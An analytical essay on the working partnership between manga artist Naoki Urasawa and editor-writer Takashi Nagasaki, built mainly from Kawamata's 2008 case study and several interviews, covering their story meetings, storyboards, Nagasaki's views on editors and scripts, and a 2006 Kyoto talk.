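The credits of *Billy Bat* list Nagasaki as a writer of the story but don't describe his week-to-week work. The best evidence for that comes from interviews with the two men, who gave the most detail between about 2004 and 2007, while they were making *20th Century Boys* and *Pluto*. Kawamata's 2008 case study of Urasawa collects much of this material.

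Kawamata compiled magazine articles and broadcasts, including an NHK television programme about each man, and did no interviews of her own. Her quotations from Urasawa cite the source and often the page. Her account of the collaboration paraphrases Nagasaki and sometimes lists three sources at the end of a paragraph, so it is hard to tell where a particular remark comes from. This makes his side of the story harder to verify than Urasawa's.

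### From the meeting to the finished pages

Urasawa began his week on a chapter with the usual story meeting, in his case with Nagasaki. Each man brought a plot, and they argued until they had made one story from the two. Kawamata mentions psychological research suggesting that groups are not necessarily good at producing ideas, and treats this pair as an exception. But she cannot know what either man would have come up with alone.

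Urasawa then drew the name, or storyboard, in about two days. Many artists find this the hardest part of the job. He sent it to Nagasaki, then produced the final pages with his assistants. Urasawa is known for drawing quickly, but he sometimes redrew a page he had already started to ink, and Nagasaki could also request changes at that stage. Neither man accepted "it's only manga" as an excuse for letting something pass.

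So Nagasaki could influence a chapter both before anything was on paper and when the pages were nearly done. Kawamata doesn't report how often Nagasaki asked for late changes or how large they were. In this routine, however, Urasawa turned the conversation into panels and dialogue. Nagasaki may have suggested some lines, but he did not hand over a finished script.

The routine had to be fast because Urasawa had six deadlines a month, four for a weekly series and two for a twice-monthly one, and drew about 130 pages. At two days each, the storyboards alone would have taken twelve days of the month.

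Kawamata writes that Urasawa kept this up for twenty years, until he had to stop work on his series in April 2006 because he had dislocated his left shoulder, which takes his weight when he draws. His therapist said an athlete with the same injury would have retired. He later went back to work with five deadlines a month. The twenty years are probably a round figure, since *Pluto* needed only one chapter a month from 2003, which should have cut his deadlines to five by then.

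This account also describes only one period. Loo reports that they worked differently on *Billy Bat*, so they may not have kept the same routine after 2008.

### Urasawa's compass

Urasawa compares Nagasaki to a compass. In the NHK programme that Kawamata quotes, he says an artist wandering alone into a story gets lost, so it is very important to have someone beckoning and telling him when he is going the wrong way. Sometimes he follows Nagasaki doubtfully, then finds that Nagasaki was right.

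At other times they disagree about where the story should go, and neither will give way. They then look for a third option, and often find one they both accept. Urasawa adds that manga has to be made quickly, and that it would be hard to keep up the quality without someone like Nagasaki to spar with.

According to Kawamata, Urasawa regards Nagasaki as someone who shares responsibility for the work, not as a sympathetic friend or a stand-in for the readers. This is a bigger role than the one Makoto Yukimura described when he called his editor "the first reader", because a reader only reacts to what the artist has made.

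If the third road was common, many of the plots belonged to neither man, and there would be little point in searching the finished books for Nagasaki's scenes. Kristiina Korpus, who edits the English *Billy Bat*, told Martin (2026), in *GVN Talking Comics*, that it doesn't feel like the work of two authors and that Nagasaki's influence is "untraceable", like that of any good editor. She was not there when they made it, so she can judge how smoothly the story reads but not who thought of what.

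Urasawa also describes a division within himself. He says he has the body of a manga artist, but his head sometimes turns into a producer's. The producer orders the artist to do something, and the artist answers that he can't. When the artist wants to rest or give up, the producer has just thought of something even more interesting. In meetings he isn't thinking as the person who will have to draw the result, so he proposes outrageous things and regrets them when he starts on the name. Speaking in 2006, in the middle of a series about robots, he gave robots as an example and complained that he couldn't even draw them.

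Kawamata combines the two ideas. In her interpretation, the producer in Urasawa's head works out a plot with Nagasaki, a producer outside it, for Urasawa the artist to draw. This fits what he says about the meetings. It also means that Urasawa could already plan stories himself and wanted another planner to argue with.

Urasawa told the novelist Miyuki Miyabe that ideas wither once you put them into words, and Kawamata says that he makes no notes while he is thinking of them. Yet his working week began with two people putting their ideas into words. Perhaps different parts of a story came to him in different ways. The big scenes arrived early as pictures, and he could take years to reach them. He mentions one in a shabby workshop, with a scientist and the plans for a robot spread out, that he drew about five years after first picturing it. There was still plenty to discuss about how the story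 would reach such scenes, and Nagasaki's plots probably mattered most there.

Urasawa could find ideas in meetings without Nagasaki. He told All the Anime in 2019 how his proposal for a medical story led to *Yawara!* instead. The editor, whom he doesn't name, looked stern and became lively only when talking about his favourite baseball team. Urasawa suggested women's judo as a joke, and the editor's eyes lit up. Urasawa said he likes to make editors happy, but he doesn't say this about Nagasaki, whom he describes as someone to disagree with.

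### Nagasaki's artist who does not draw

Kawamata reports that Nagasaki has said both that a manga belongs to the artist who draws it and that an editor is a manga artist who does not draw, and is jointly responsible for the work. The remarks seem to conflict, because an artist would normally have some claim to the result. Takao Saito's advice helps reconcile them, since an editor can share the blame for a bad story even if the book isn't his.

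Kawamata also cites Kentaro Takekuma, a manga artist and story writer who wrote about Nagasaki in 2006. Takekuma thinks authors have some madness in them and live partly in the next world. He compares the editor to an *itako*, a traditional Japanese medium who speaks for the dead, because the editor has to keep one foot in this world and put the other in the madness. This resembles Urasawa's comparison to a compass, but it also implies that the editor could get lost.

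When the two men spoke at Kyoto Seika University in 2006, Nagasaki was reluctant to call himself a producer. According to the translation on ComiPress, he said with a bitter smile that his "workload is the same as a manga editor's". The translation is rough in places, so he may have meant that he did the same kind of work as an editor, not the same amount. The newspaper reporter wasn't persuaded and credited him with bringing the idea of a producer into manga from film and music.

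His 2017 talk to aspiring story writers helps explain his modesty about the word. He compared manga with film or television, with the story writer as scriptwriter, the editor as producer, and the artist as director, cast, camera crew and composer. If every editor is a producer, the title doesn't set Nagasaki apart from his former colleagues. But NHK describes his job as much broader than most people's idea of editing, covering everything except the drawing, from planning and scripts to advertising.

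The comparison fits Nagasaki's work with other artists better than his work with Urasawa. In it, one person writes the script and another directs, but Urasawa helped invent the plot before he directed it. Nagasaki did part of the scriptwriter's job and part of the producer's at the same time.

In the same talk he said that the artist determines whether a manga becomes a hit, and that a good artist can turn a boring script into one. In 2018 he called the artist the lead and the writer a supporting player. This is generous for a writer, and he had no obvious reason to play down his profession to people who wanted to join it.

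Urasawa's own career is a partial test of Nagasaki's claim. Kawamata writes that *Yawara!* sold 30 million copies in seven years. Sales fell with *Happy!*, which Urasawa wrote and drew for the same magazine, and people said he was the only one who hadn't given up on it. His name alone was clearly not enough to keep sales up. But Kawamata also writes that his drawing had not caught up with the drama he was attempting, which was full of envy and spite. If that was why sales fell, the fall doesn't contradict Nagasaki's claim.

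### The scripts nobody else may change

Nagasaki's condition that others must not change his scripts seems out of place in his partnership with Urasawa, because the two worked by arguing. He could hardly expect Urasawa to attack the plots he brought to meetings and also insist that they stay unchanged.

The condition most likely applies to his work with other artists. He stated it in a 2018 interview with a Shogakukan website, the first in a series on manga story writers. The headline used his pen name, Richard Woo, with his real name in brackets. He has never used that pen name for his work with Urasawa.

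When Nagasaki worked with Urasawa, at least around 2007, he had no such script to protect. The two men talked, and then Urasawa drew a storyboard, which was the first thing on paper. The requests for changes that Kawamata mentions went the other way, from Nagasaki to Urasawa. *Billy Bat* could be an exception, since Nagasaki had a full story credit and the two had changed their method. If he wrote scripts for it, he may have wanted the same protection for them.

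Even with other artists, the condition is less strict than it sounds, because he is open to good suggestions. He also said in 2018 that how much he does on a series depends on what the editor and the artist want from him. He seems to object mainly to others rewriting his work without his knowledge.

Urasawa has a similar concern about adaptations. He told Silverman that he has asked to check all the scripts since the *Yawara!* anime. He looked over those for the *20th Century Boys* films, but they were "the property of the director", so there was little he could do. Nagasaki compares the manga artist to the director, which would let the artist do as he liked with the script. But Nagasaki's condition gives the writer more protection than Urasawa thought he had with the films.

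### Why they wanted artists to choose their editors

The Kyoto talk took place in November 2006, at the university's new manga department. (Kawamata's list of sources dates it to 8 November 2008, but she viewed the university's page about it in May 2008, and the page's address points to 2006.) The *Kobe Shimbun* report, which ComiPress translated, was mostly about the relationship between artists and editors.

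Urasawa told the audience that he could already draw when he started out, but that he found creating drama painful and was still struggling with it during *Master Keaton*. He said it was extremely hard for an artist to be his own producer on a weekly series, and that he needed a good editor to look at the work objectively and give him directions. He thought other artists didn't realise how important editors were. He complained that publishers transferred good editors, and proposed that artists should be able to choose their own.

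Urasawa gave an example of the problem thirteen years later, when All the Anime asked why he is credited as a writer only on the later volumes of *Master Keaton*. He said the characters had been his idea and he had expected to write the stories too. The editorial team thought that a man in his twenties who was also drawing *Yawara!* would not have time, so it brought in story writers. Their stories weren't what he had imagined, so he and the editorial side began holding separate story meetings and used the results in the manga. When the editors changed, these close discussions were no longer possible, and he had to take the lead.

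Urasawa did not name the editor he lost. It was probably Nagasaki, because Shogakukan's revised credits list Nagasaki as a writer of the first five volumes and Urasawa as a writer of the rest. If so, Nagasaki can't have been in charge of Urasawa's work continuously since the debut, contrary to what the newspaper report implies.

Urasawa also said that he alone came up with all the stories in the last two volumes. This claim is much firmer than anything he said in Kyoto, where Nagasaki sat with him. He made it 25 years after the series ended and long after the death of Hajime Kimura, the credited writer. But Urasawa also admits that he relied on the meetings for as long as he had them, so his account as a whole is not simply self-serving.

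The two men seldom saw each other except for work. Nagasaki said in Kyoto that artists and editors should be "only connected by their work, or their relationship will go bad". Their work together sometimes went beyond making manga, and in 2008 they both took guest teaching posts at Nagoya Zokei University, where they taught manga classes two or three times a year.
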